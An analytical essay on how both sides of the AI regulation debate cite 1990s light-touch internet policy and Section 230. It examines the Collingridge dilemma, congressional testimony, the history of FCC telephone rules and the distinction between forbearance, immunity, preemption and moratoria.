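# Early internet forbearance and Section 230 as a precedent in debates over AI regulation

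## What is the dispute about, and what background does it need?

In the 1990s the United States government let most of the commercial internet grow without new regulation. It relied on markets, companies' own rules and existing law, an approach called light-touch policy. In February 1996 Congress added a legal protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a libel on a message board, the person libeled can generally sue the poster but not the company that runs the board. American companies went on to dominate the internet in most of the world.

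Both sides of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) now cite that decade, either as proof that governments should wait before they regulate a new technology or as proof that waiting was a mistake. The case for waiting appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the record of a May 2025 hearing. The committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, credited the light touch with the investment and productivity boom of the late 1990s and urged Congress to treat AI the same way. Ten months later, Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued the opposite before the same committee. His *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) describes Section 230 as a shield that Congress gave to an infant industry and could not take back once the industry had grown. Senators of both parties criticised the shield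 at that hearing, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026), so the split does not run neatly along party lines. Dickinson (2025) takes neither side in *Section 230*, calling the statute the most important law in the history of the internet and also one of the most flawed.

### Internet providers, website hosts and AI developers

An internet service provider sells access to the internet. In the mid-1990s, it usually gave customers a telephone number for their modems to dial. The provider carried data between the customer's computer and the rest of the network but did not create it. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes the "last mile", the physical line to the customer, as the chokepoint of that period, because whoever controlled it could keep competitors out.

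A website host stores files on its own computers and sends them to anyone who asks for them. Some hosts do little more than rent out storage. Others are platforms, which host, rank or distribute their users' content, as Facebook and YouTube do. In the 1990s one company often did several of these jobs. America Online and Prodigy sold dial-up connections and also ran message boards for their customers.

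A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It gathers a large amount of text and other data, runs a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that data well, trains it further to shape its behaviour, and then sells access. When a customer types a request, the model generates an answer that no other user wrote. Carson relies on this difference between a platform, which passes on other people's words, and a developer, which chose the data and training that produced the model's words.

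Recent bills identify these developers by the amount of computation they use. A 2026 Utah bill covered anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, uses the same computing threshold.

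### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether to wait before regulating a technology is an old question. The usual reference is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a book by David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain. Collingridge argued that a society could easily steer a technology early in its life, but nobody knows enough then about its harms to justify the effort, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

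Research alone cannot remove the early ignorance. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people use it widely and build it into their economic and social life. This integration also makes the technology hard to change later, because other machines, businesses and habits adjust to it and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and the term applies equally to an industry or a law that has become expensive or politically hard to change.

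Put this way, the dilemma favours neither camp. People who want to wait stress that a legislature that does not understand a technology will probably write bad rules for it. People who want to act early stress entrenchment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the second position and uses the example of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that in 1988 infected between 5 and 10 percent of all internet-connected machines within a day. The report regards the failure to build security into the network at that point as a missed opportunity that still causes harm today. The episode is good evidence that early design choices last, but it came before the commercial internet and so bears only indirectly on the policy of the 1990s.

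Uncertainty about an industry's future can also be an argument against promising to leave it alone. Carson points out that when Congress passed Section 230, Google did not exist and Facebook was eight years away. He concludes that Congress should not have given broad protection to an industry whose future it could not foresee. Those who favor waiting to regulate use the same facts to argue that Congress could hardly have written sensible rules for Google before it existed.

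*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's work to AI, points out that he did not think the dilemma hopeless. He advised preferring decisions that can be corrected. He defined a decision's "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice is wrong. By this reasoning, a power system with many small units is better than one with a few enormous plants, even if the large plants produce cheaper electricity. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become established.

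Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with this larger argument. They also fault Collingridge for never explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful companies and ministries.

He wrote about reactors and tower blocks, but his test also applies to legislation. If a law, or a decision not to pass one, turns out to be a mistake, who can correct it, and how hard will that be?

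### Forbearance, immunity, preemption and moratorium

Much of the argument about the 1990s treats several separate government choices as one policy. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), for example, says that for much of the internet's history the response to harmful content was to do very little, and it cites Section 230 as the American version of that approach. But Section 230 bars some lawsuits, and a government can choose to do that independently of whether it does little about harmful content in other ways.

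Forbearance means declining to make or apply regulation that one has the power to make or apply. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is an example. Brookings notes that it rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies but did not address the emerging internet. Forbearance leaves existing law in force, so courts can still hear cases about fraud committed online. It is legally the easiest of these choices to reverse, because there is nothing to repeal and any legislature or agency with the necessary power can start writing rules at any time. The obstacle is political, because by then the industry may be rich, popular and well represented in the capital.

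Immunity, or a liability shield, bars courts from holding a class of defendants liable for certain harms. Section 230 is the internet's main example. Only Congress can repeal it, which takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Even after a repeal, Carson argues, judges would have little precedent to work from, because the shield was so broad that courts never developed ordinary rules for when a platform should be liable for harm.

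He calls the statute "frozen in place", which is too strong. Congress added an exception in 2018, and courts can narrow the statute's protection by reinterpreting it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from suit. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, object that the ruling removes the statute's main benefit, which was getting baseless cases dismissed as early as possible. Whether or not they are right, the ruling narrowed a protection that courts had read broadly for almost thirty years, without any vote in Congress.

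Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Section 230 does this in a subsection that bars liability under any state law inconsistent with the rest of the section. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) remarks that any state that wants to regulate online speech therefore has to consider the federal statute first. States cannot reverse preemption themselves, so a state legislature that notices a new harm can only ask Congress to act or hope that a court reads the federal law narrowly. The technology industry responds that fifty sets of rules also cause problems. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that one panelist, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, gave the example of state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information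 they could use to do it.

Floor preemption is a milder form of preemption in which federal law overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, proposed in November 2026 to rewrite the bill this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Unlike a statute, it can be revoked by a later president. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, a privacy lawyer, who denies that a president has the authority to eliminate state laws at all.

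Carson says that the AI preemption proposals before Congress in March 2026 amounted to immunity. A proposal has that effect only if it overrides the state law under which people sue for injuries, because most such suits in the United States rest on state law. If a bill blocks new state rules on AI but leaves ordinary negligence law alone, an injured person can still sue. The FRONTIER Act, which came four months after his testimony, preserves generally applicable law, so his claim fits it less well.

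A moratorium bans making or enforcing a kind of law or tax for a fixed period. For example, in 1998 Congress banned certain internet taxes for three years, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. If nobody acts, a moratorium ends, while forbearance, immunity and preemption continue. In principle, this makes a moratorium the easiest of the four to correct. But an end date is little protection if Congress keeps extending it, as it did with the internet tax ban.

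The AI proposals that go by this name also involve preemption, because they would bar the states from acting for a set number of years. The version that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have lasted ten years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a three-year version the following June. Whether a given period is too long depends on how fast the technology moves. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the panel that Keith covered.

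### Timeline, 1993 to 2026

- April 1993: The Clinton administration proposes the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would give the government a way to read messages.
- May 1995: A New York trial court, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, holds that a service which moderates its message boards can be liable as their publisher.
- 8 February 1996: President Clinton signs the Telecommunications Act, which contains Section 230.
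- July 1997: The White House issues a framework for electronic commerce under which the private sector should lead.
- November 1997: A federal appeals court, in *Zeran v. America Online*, reads Section 230 as protecting a service even after it has notice of harmful content.
- October 1998: Congress passes the internet tax moratorium.
- January 2000: The Commerce Department relaxes export controls on encryption.
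- February 2016: Congress makes the tax moratorium permanent.
- April 2018: The FOSTA-SESTA law cuts an exception for sex trafficking into Section 230.
- October 2022: The European Union adopts the Digital Services Act, its main law on platforms.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: Britain's Online Safety Act becomes law.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
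- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which, as Broadband Breakfast reports, directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- 18 March 2026: The Senate Commerce Committee holds its hearing on thirty years of Section 230.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI.
- 23 July 2026: Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduce the FRONTIER Act.
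- 10 August 2026: The Ninth Circuit rules that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from suit.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes her outline of a FRONTIER Act with floor preemption.

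## How do the two camps use the 1990s in arguing about AI?

Speakers at congressional hearings usually summarize the history of the 1990s in a sentence or two. Each camp's full argument has four premises, and a person can accept some and reject others.

### The argument for another light touch

Cruz and his allies put this argument to Congress in 2025:

1. In the 1990s Washington wrote few new rules for the internet and kept the states from adding many of their own.
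2. This restraint is a main reason why American companies came to lead the world in digital technology.
3. Existing law could deal with harms after they appeared.
4. AI today is in the position of the internet then.

They conclude that Congress should hold back again and should stop the states from regulating in its place.

Cruz gave his fullest account of the history when he opened the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing. According to the committee's transcript, he pointed to three decisions: Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act, President Clinton pursued trade agreements that protected American technology exports, and Congress suspended internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. As proof of success, he cited the boom in productivity and investment and hundreds of thousands of new jobs. He also compared American and European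 growth since 1993, though he credited shale drilling as well as technology for the gap.

Some of his details are wrong. He described the tax moratorium as lasting ten years, but Congress first set it at three. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said at two conferences that September that Clinton had signed an executive order establishing the light touch. He probably meant the July 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which was a statement of policy. His argument still holds despite these errors, but a ten-year ban and a presidential order would have been firmer commitments than the ones the government made.

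The phrase "born free" comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that Congress had let digital technology be born free and not "into a regulatory cage". He asked members to imagine fifty "State Computer Bureaus", or one California commission, licensing every aspect of interstate computing. He argued that the United States would not have become the leader in digital technology under such a system, and that Congress should now "work the same magic" for AI. Earlier that year, in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he had offered as proof of success government figures showing that the American digital economy produced over $4 trillion of gross output and supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022. Those figures can't establish why the sector grew so large.

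Cruz and Thierer both rely heavily on existing law. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, an opinion article from September 2025, Cruz wrote that criminal, tort, contract, child safety and consumer protection laws already govern AI, which makes state AI laws "needlessly duplicative and punitive". He told a hearing the same month that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI" (transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). Thierer adds civil rights law, product recalls and lawsuits over defective products. Under the moratorium he favoured, states could still have passed new laws that applied to all technologies alike, if they did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI.

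Cruz's own bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let a company ask for a federal rule to be waived for two years. The company would have to reduce the risks to health and consumers and report unexpected incidents, and Congress would learn which rules agencies waived most often. Cruz presented the idea as modelled on the 1990s, but the resemblance is loose. By his account, the government then refrained from writing new rules for a new industry, whereas a sandbox suspends existing rules, such as the ones on electronic medical records that he blames for holding up medical AI.

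Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the comparison at the May hearing. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he wanted "what happened with the Internet" to happen again. Departing from his script, he described learning to program in his attic in St. Louis during the internet boom, and said the AI revolution would not have happened in America without that boom. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), the written version, is about chips, energy and the progress of AI models, and contains no argument from internet policy. His spoken opening did not name any law of the 1990s either. He credited an American spirit of innovation and support for entrepreneurs, which is little evidence that light regulation caused the boom.

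Altman wanted a single light federal framework from Congress. He found it "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with fifty sets of regulations, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. The industry's trade groups make the same complaint, as Schruers did with his example of the age-verification laws. This complaint doesn't depend on any view of the 1990s, because any conflict between state rules would exist whether or not light regulation contributed to the internet's success.

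### The argument against another Section 230

The critics' argument is mainly Carson's:

1. Congress shielded internet companies from lawsuits while the industry was in its infancy.
2. Congress did not foresee the harms that the industry would go on to cause.
3. The shield then kept courts, states and Congress itself from correcting the mistake.
4. Overriding state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place would repeat the pattern.

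He concludes that Congress should not override state law unless it supplies a real federal framework in exchange.

In his March 2026 testimony, Carson calls Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that settles who will govern an industry but not how. He thinks such laws are especially dangerous early on. "The first meta-law often becomes the last major law", he told the senators, because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections. Section 230 left judges without precedents and overrode state legislatures before anyone could see how their laws worked. Only Congress was left to act, and any new scheme there had to begin by removing a statute that had become politically untouchable.

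The mechanism is plausible, but Carson gives only one example of it, which is weak support for "often". Thierer lists several other federal laws that displaced state rules on airline prices and routes, railroad safety and medical devices. All of them are at least partly meta-laws by Carson's definition. Carson could reply that preemption for railroads and medical devices came with a federal safety regulator, which is the bargain he wants for AI. Airline prices are a harder case for him, because the ban on state regulation of them was part of a federal deregulation.

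Carson gives two accounts of who was to blame for Section 230 and does not choose between them. In the first, Congress was at fault because it should have left liability for users' posts to the courts, which could have developed rules case by case. Congress did have good reason to protect services that moderate in good faith, because the New York court in *Stratton Oakmont* had made moderation a source of liability, and Carson calls that part of the statute "very reasonable". In the second account, the statute was defensible and the judges who applied it were at fault. Before 1996 a distributor, such as a bookshop, could be liable for material it knew to be unlawful, but the 1997 *Zeran* decision abolished that rule for online services. Later courts extended the protection to product design and to the algorithms that promote posts.

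Carson treats the choice between these accounts as unimportant because the result was the same, but it matters for a legislator drafting an AI bill. If Congress was at fault, the lesson is to avoid protecting young industries, but if the courts were at fault, a more carefully worded liability shield might have worked.

The idea that AI preemption would be a new Section 230 comes from an essay that Carson published six months before he testified, so it is not the view of a second, independent critic. Carson (2025), in *A New Section 230*, draws three parallels:

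- **Child safety:** Section 230 weakened companies' incentive to design for children's well-being. In September 2025 parents told a Senate subcommittee about self-harm and suicide among children who had used AI chatbots.
- **Elections:** Disinformation spread on platforms that Section 230 protected. State legislatures are now leading the response to AI-made fakes of candidates, and preemption could sweep their laws away.
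- **Accountability:** People harmed by social media could rarely get a remedy in court, and preemption would put people harmed by AI in the same position.

The parallel about accountability is the most directly relevant to the argument, because it concerns how preemption would affect lawsuits. The other two show that AI can cause kinds of harm similar to those caused by social media, but a reader could accept both and still doubt that preemption would work like Section 230.

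Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, also call the immunity a mistake that lawmakers should not repeat, but they share only part of Carson's argument. They worry that AI companies might escape ordinary law, and they say little about preemption. They want Congress to affirm that existing consumer protection law covers AI, and to pass a separate law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons.

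Two facts they report also complicate Carson's case. American courts have begun to get around Section 230 by treating addictive features as product defects, so the law may have delayed correction for decades without preventing it. Plaintiffs are also already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, with one settlement so far, so these companies do not have the protection today that platforms had in the years after *Zeran*.

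### People who draw a mixed lesson

Schonander and MacCarthy accept much of the case for light-touch regulation. They describe a widespread view that the exemption from liability made the modern internet possible, "with its many positive attributes". But they also blame the exemption for disinformation, extremism and damage to children's mental health. These positions are compatible, because a law can help an industry grow and also let it harm other people.

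Altman was less enthusiastic about leaving AI alone than his story about St. Louis suggests. When Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked him whether self-regulation was sufficient at present, he answered "No". He thought some policy was good but feared that it could easily go too far. He was content for government to adopt technical standards after the industry had worked them out, but nervous about setting them too early. He also warned the Senate Commerce Committee that it was "a little bit dangerous" to discuss AI in the terms used for social media, because people mostly use AI one on one. If he is right, critics should be careful about using the harms of social media as a guide. The same difference is a reason for caution about the comparison with the internet boom, which Altman himself had made earlier in the hearing.

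Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, reminded Cruz of Cruz's own example in favour of pausing state AI laws, that "this worked for the internet". In the same answer, Smith said the pause would let the federal government lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". Nobody reviewed websites for safety before they opened in 1996, so Smith was supporting the pause while expecting much more federal involvement than the early internet had.

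Thierer is also open to federal rules. He would put the safety of frontier models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also says that Congress could consider transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". He does not explain whether these rules would increase or limit developers' liability, the point that would matter most to Carson.

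Cruz's legislative record is mixed too. At the conferences where he praised Clinton's policy, he promoted a bill to keep children under 13 off social media and to stop platforms from using algorithms to push posts to anyone under 17. He also took credit for the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. Each measure responds to a harm that, in his view, existing law had failed to stop. This record best fits a policy of waiting at first, then passing narrow laws against specific harms as they become visible. Carson predicts that under such a policy the political will to act later "will fail to materialize". The Take It Down Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2, is evidence against that prediction, although it deals with one unusually clear harm.

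### Prior rules and immunity from suit

The two camps are often talking about different things. Cruz and Thierer praise the absence of prior rules, which let people open a website without a licence or a government safety review. Carson attacks the immunity that often kept people from suing a website that had hurt them. A government can choose either one without the other, so it is consistent to admire the freedom to launch and regret the immunity.

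Carson and Thierer agree more on this point than they appear to, because both describe ordinary liability. In one of Carson's accounts of what should have happened in 1996, judges would have developed rules over time "in response to actual harm caused". Thierer wants states to police harmful uses of AI after the event, through laws that apply to everyone.

Advocates of light-touch regulation tend to leave out Section 230, which fits awkwardly into their argument. Cruz does not name it in his May 2025 opening statement or his September article, and Thierer does not name it in either testimony, although both men cite with approval the Telecommunications Act, which included it. The omission matters because they rely on existing law to address harms, and Section 230 removed part of that law for platforms. They could argue that this immunity helped the internet succeed, but they would then have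 to admit that the success depended partly on blocking the kind of lawsuits they now offer as the public's protection against AI.

The critics' argument also has a gap. Even if Carson is right about everything that followed from Section 230, Congress could avoid repeating that mistake by refusing to give AI developers immunity, without passing any safety rules for AI. The case for rules in advance needs further support, such as evidence that some AI harms would be too large or too sudden for a lawsuit to put right afterwards.

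The two camps disagree directly about preemption. Carson says it would displace state tort and consumer protection law, while Thierer says general state laws would stay in force. Who is right depends on the text of the bill.

They would still disagree about state laws written specifically for AI. Thierer wants Congress to override those on frontier models, because the laws impose costs outside the states that pass them and state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He and Cruz worry that small companies can't afford the paperwork. Carson answers that the states are acting while Congress stalls, and that the frontier labs complaining of a patchwork of state laws are among the best-funded companies in the world.

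### Which premises can be tested?

Most of the eight premises are factual claims. Once people agree on what counts as light policy, for example, they can check statutes, agency decisions and court rulings to see whether policy was light. Thierer's favourable precedents include the Copyright Act of 1976 and the Telecommunications Act, which are long, detailed laws, so he cannot mean an absence of legislation when he refers to a light touch.

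It is harder to test whether the light touch caused American success, because nobody can rerun the decade under different rules. The best available evidence is a comparison with countries or industries where policy differed but other conditions were similar. Schonander and MacCarthy say that Europe soon adopted an exemption like Section 230. If so, the immunity does little to explain any difference between the two economies, though other parts of American policy may have contributed. The claim about existing law can be tested by looking at particular harms, such as the misuse of personal data, and checking whether anyone obtained a remedy and how long it took.

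The critics' premise that protection came early is the easiest to check. Carson says that only 7 percent of Americans had access to the internet in 1996. Whether the harms were unforeseen depends on what people were warning about at the time. Dismissed lawsuits and failed amendments can help show whether the shield blocked correction, but answering that question also requires estimating what courts and legislatures would have done without the shield.

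The comparison between AI and the early internet depends partly on facts that researchers can measure: how many firms compete, how much it costs to enter the market and how fast the technology changes. It also depends on judgments that measurement can't settle, about how much risk the public should accept in return for faster growth and whether Congress or the states should decide.

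## How light was American internet policy in the 1990s?

American internet policy in the 1990s was light for websites, which needed no licence or safety review, but not for the telephone lines most people used to reach them. Regulators told telephone companies whom they had to serve and what they could charge. People who call the policy light usually have websites in mind.

### The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce

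The clearest statement of light-touch policy is *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published on 1 July 1997. Eighteen federal agencies contributed to it under Ira Magaziner, a senior presidential adviser. Magaziner called it a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). It had five principles:

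1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to act, it should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple.
4. Governments should recognise that the internet is unusual, and should not assume that the rules for telephones, radio and television fit it.
5. The same legal principles should apply to online commerce across state and national borders.

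The administration argued that rules tied to a particular technology would probably be out of date before they took effect. It also worried that bad rules would become entrenched, so it wanted countries to agree quickly on a tariff-free internet, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". This reverses Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology and its industry become entrenched before regulators act.

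The paper allowed for some government action. The administration accepted that government should protect consumers from fraud and false claims online, and it thought electronic payments might one day need safety rules. It left privacy mostly to industry codes but warned that it would reconsider if they failed.

The Framework was a report, as Clinton himself called it, not the executive order that Cruz takes it for. Cruz also made this mistake after the May 2025 hearing, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. On the day the Framework was released, however, Clinton also signed an order to the heads of executive departments and agencies, published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997). He directed them to follow the five principles in any future action on electronic commerce, added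 13 specific instructions and asked for progress reports every six months. Such a memorandum binds the agencies under a president much as an executive order does, so Cruz is close to right on the substance.

He makes a larger error when he says that Clinton signed the policy "into law". A presidential memorandum cannot bind Congress, the states or a later president. Clinton also could not use one to command the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates telephones, radio and television. The FCC made most of the decisions about the network itself.

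The memorandum was also slightly less opposed to regulation than the report. The report called for a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach", while Clinton asked his agencies only for a market-oriented one, and he dropped the word "minimalist" from the third principle. He asked for restraint in some areas, telling the Treasury, for instance, to seek an agreement against new taxes that discriminated against internet commerce. But he also asked for more law, including new copyright treaties and a uniform commercial code for electronic transactions.

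### Rules on speech and copying

Congress had endorsed a similar policy a year earlier, in the opening part of Section 230. *Digital Tornado*, an FCC staff paper (Werbach, 1997), quotes Congress's declared aim of preserving a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". That passage only states an aim, while the operative part of Section 230 limits lawsuits and does not prevent Congress from writing new rules for the internet.

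The Communications Decency Act, the same law that contained Section 230, made it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to anyone under 18 over the internet. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had required a credit card or an adult access code, or had taken other effective steps in good faith to keep minors out. Because website operators usually could not tell how old a visitor was, the ban also threatened ordinary adult speech.

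Federal judges suspended the ban before prosecutors could use it, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997, five days before the White House released the Framework. The Court held that Congress had suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a constitutional right to send and receive. It also refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, where the scarcity of frequencies and the way programmes enter the home had justified tighter rules. Werbach had made the same distinction in his paper three months earlier. The Court left in place the ban on obscene material, a much narrower category.

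Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law, the Child Online Protection Act, and the courts blocked it too. Thierer credits the internet's freedom to "wise bipartisan decisions that Congress made in the 1990s", but for speech, at least some of the credit belongs to the First Amendment and to judges who overruled Congress.

The FCC did hold back from regulating internet content. Werbach reports that it never asked whether its rules for radio and television should cover similar services online, although live audio was already common on the web. Cigarette and gambling companies that could not advertise on the air were free to open websites.

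Copyright is the main exception. One part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed in October 1998, prohibits people from breaking the technical locks that publishers put on digital works and from selling tools for doing so. This restriction was new, and it implemented the copyright treaties that Clinton had told his Commerce Department to pursue.

The other part deals with websites whose users post copyrighted work without permission. It gives these sites a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability that holds only while they meet certain conditions. The procedure, known as notice and takedown, works like this:

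1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the infringing material.
2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice claiming that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host then restores the material after about two weeks, unless the owner goes to court.

A host that follows these steps generally owes no damages. It must also shut out repeat infringers, and it loses protection if it knows about infringing material and leaves it up. Section 230 has no such conditions, but it does not cover copyright. After 1998, a company could lose its protection for ignoring a complaint about a pirated song, but usually not for ignoring one about a libel. Congress was able to write conditional legal protection in the 1990s when an organised industry demanded it.

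Even so, Larry Sonsini, a lawyer whose clients included Google and Netscape, recalls "a forgiving regulatory environment" in the Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024). He says it did not feel unusual, because semiconductors and personal computers had also developed with little regulation. The rules on telephone lines restrained the companies that owned the lines, so his clients had less reason to notice them.

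### The Computer Inquiries

In 1966, three years before researchers linked the first four machines of the network that became the internet, the FCC began to consider how to treat computers on the telephone network. Its three rounds of decisions are known as the Computer Inquiries. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) gives the fullest account of them. Oxman was an FCC lawyer and had some reason to flatter his agency, but the rules he describes are public record.

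In its first inquiry, which ended in 1971, the FCC settled two questions. One was whether to regulate companies that processed data over telephone lines as telephone companies. The FCC concluded that it had wide discretion to regulate services offered by wire, but it chose to leave the data business alone after finding that anyone could enter it. This was forbearance in the strict sense, a quarter of a century before Clinton's Framework.

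The FCC also had to decide how to treat telephone companies that wanted to sell data processing themselves. They owned the lines that every competitor needed, so they could overcharge competitors or give them poor service. They could also use money from their captive telephone customers to subsidise the new business. The FCC let them enter the market on condition that they set up a separate company for data services and treated rival firms exactly as they treated that company, including in how quickly they installed lines and how well they maintained those lines.

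In the second inquiry, decided in 1980, the FCC distinguished "basic" from "enhanced" services. A basic service only moves information from one place to another, while an enhanced service also processes, stores or changes it. With voicemail, for example, the telephone call is basic and the mailbox is enhanced. The FCC kept regulating basic services but not enhanced ones, and when internet access arrived, it counted as enhanced.

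In the third inquiry, the FCC replaced the separate-company rule with accounting checks and similar safeguards. An appeals court told it to explain that change better. Telephone companies still had to sell basic service separately from their own data services and offer it to competitors at published rates.

Oxman's term "unregulation" describes only one side of this policy. The FCC left data companies unregulated but placed detailed duties on telephone companies to benefit them. Modem users also benefited from FCC intervention. AT&T used to forbid customers to attach any device it had not supplied, and it warned them of penalties if they used the Carterfone, a device invented in 1959 that connected telephones to mobile radios. The FCC struck down AT&T's rule in 1968. In 1975 it adopted technical standards under which people could plug in equipment from any manufacturer, and this later allowed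 them to buy a modem without asking the telephone company.

### Why dial-up providers needed the access-charge exemption

A further decision, in 1983, determined what internet providers paid for using the telephone network. It mattered because of the way dial-up access worked:

1. The provider rented ordinary business lines from the local telephone company and connected them to a bank of modems. Its customers dialled in, usually with a local call.
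2. Long-distance telephone companies also depended on local lines. They had to pay the local company an "access charge" for every minute of every call, at both ends.
3. Data services used local lines to exchange information across state borders, so they looked a little like long-distance companies. The FCC nevertheless decided to treat them as customers of the telephone network and exempted them from access charges.
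4. The provider therefore paid a flat rate for each business line. Any per-minute fees on such lines applied only to outgoing calls, and a provider's lines received calls.
5. An extra hour online added nothing to the provider's telephone bill unless so many people were connected that it needed more lines. It could sell unlimited access for a fixed monthly price.

If the access charge had been one cent a minute, a customer who spent an hour a day online would have cost the provider about $18 a month in access charges alone, when a typical subscription cost about $20. Providers would have had to raise their prices or charge by the minute.

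Small firms also benefited, because they could start with a few phone lines and a few hundred customers. By 1999 more than 6,000 providers offered dial-up access, and over 95 percent of Americans could choose from at least four local ones, according to figures Oxman cites. He contrasts this with Britain, where users paid by the minute for the local call even if their provider charged a flat fee. American providers took in over $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe.

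The comparison shows that metering mattered, but the exemption cannot explain all of the difference. British users paid the telephone company for their own calls, whereas the American exemption covered what the internet provider paid. Cheap dial-up in the United States also required flat-rate local calling for households, which was how telephone companies and state regulators had long priced local service. Both the exemption and flat-rate calling arose within a regulated telephone system. Local telephone companies kept asking the FCC to end the exemption, so keeping it was a continuing choice by the regulator.

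### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Cruz is partly right that Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act. Thierer points to one section that bars states from keeping anyone out of the telephone business, and another that requires regulators to forbear from regulating in certain cases. Werbach quotes Congress as wanting a "pro-competitive deregulatory" policy.

But permission to compete with a monopoly is of little use if the monopoly controls the only line into each house. Congress therefore required all telephone carriers to connect their networks with one another. It also required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors and let them install equipment in company buildings. The FCC then had to work out the prices and technical terms. Brookings counts more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to carry out the act, and concludes that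 the act redirected regulation without ending it.

These duties applied directly to internet access. In 1998 the FCC confirmed that they covered digital subscriber lines (DSL), which carry fast data over ordinary copper telephone wire. The next year it strengthened competitors' rights to space in telephone company buildings. A new firm could now lease a copper line from the local monopoly and compete with it by selling a fast connection over that line.

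The FCC treated cable lines differently from telephone lines. In two decisions in early 1999, it declined to regulate internet access over cable, and cable companies did not have to open their networks to rival providers. Oxman presents this as the same market-driven policy the FCC had followed for thirty years. It seems closer to the opposite of the telephone policy, which required the owner of the wire to share it. He notes that the number of cable modems almost doubled to nearly one million in the first half of 1999, but six months of growth from a small base is weak evidence of which policy was better.

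The Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended telephone subsidies to schools, libraries and rural health clinics. Telephone carriers had to pay into the fund for these subsidies, but internet providers did not.
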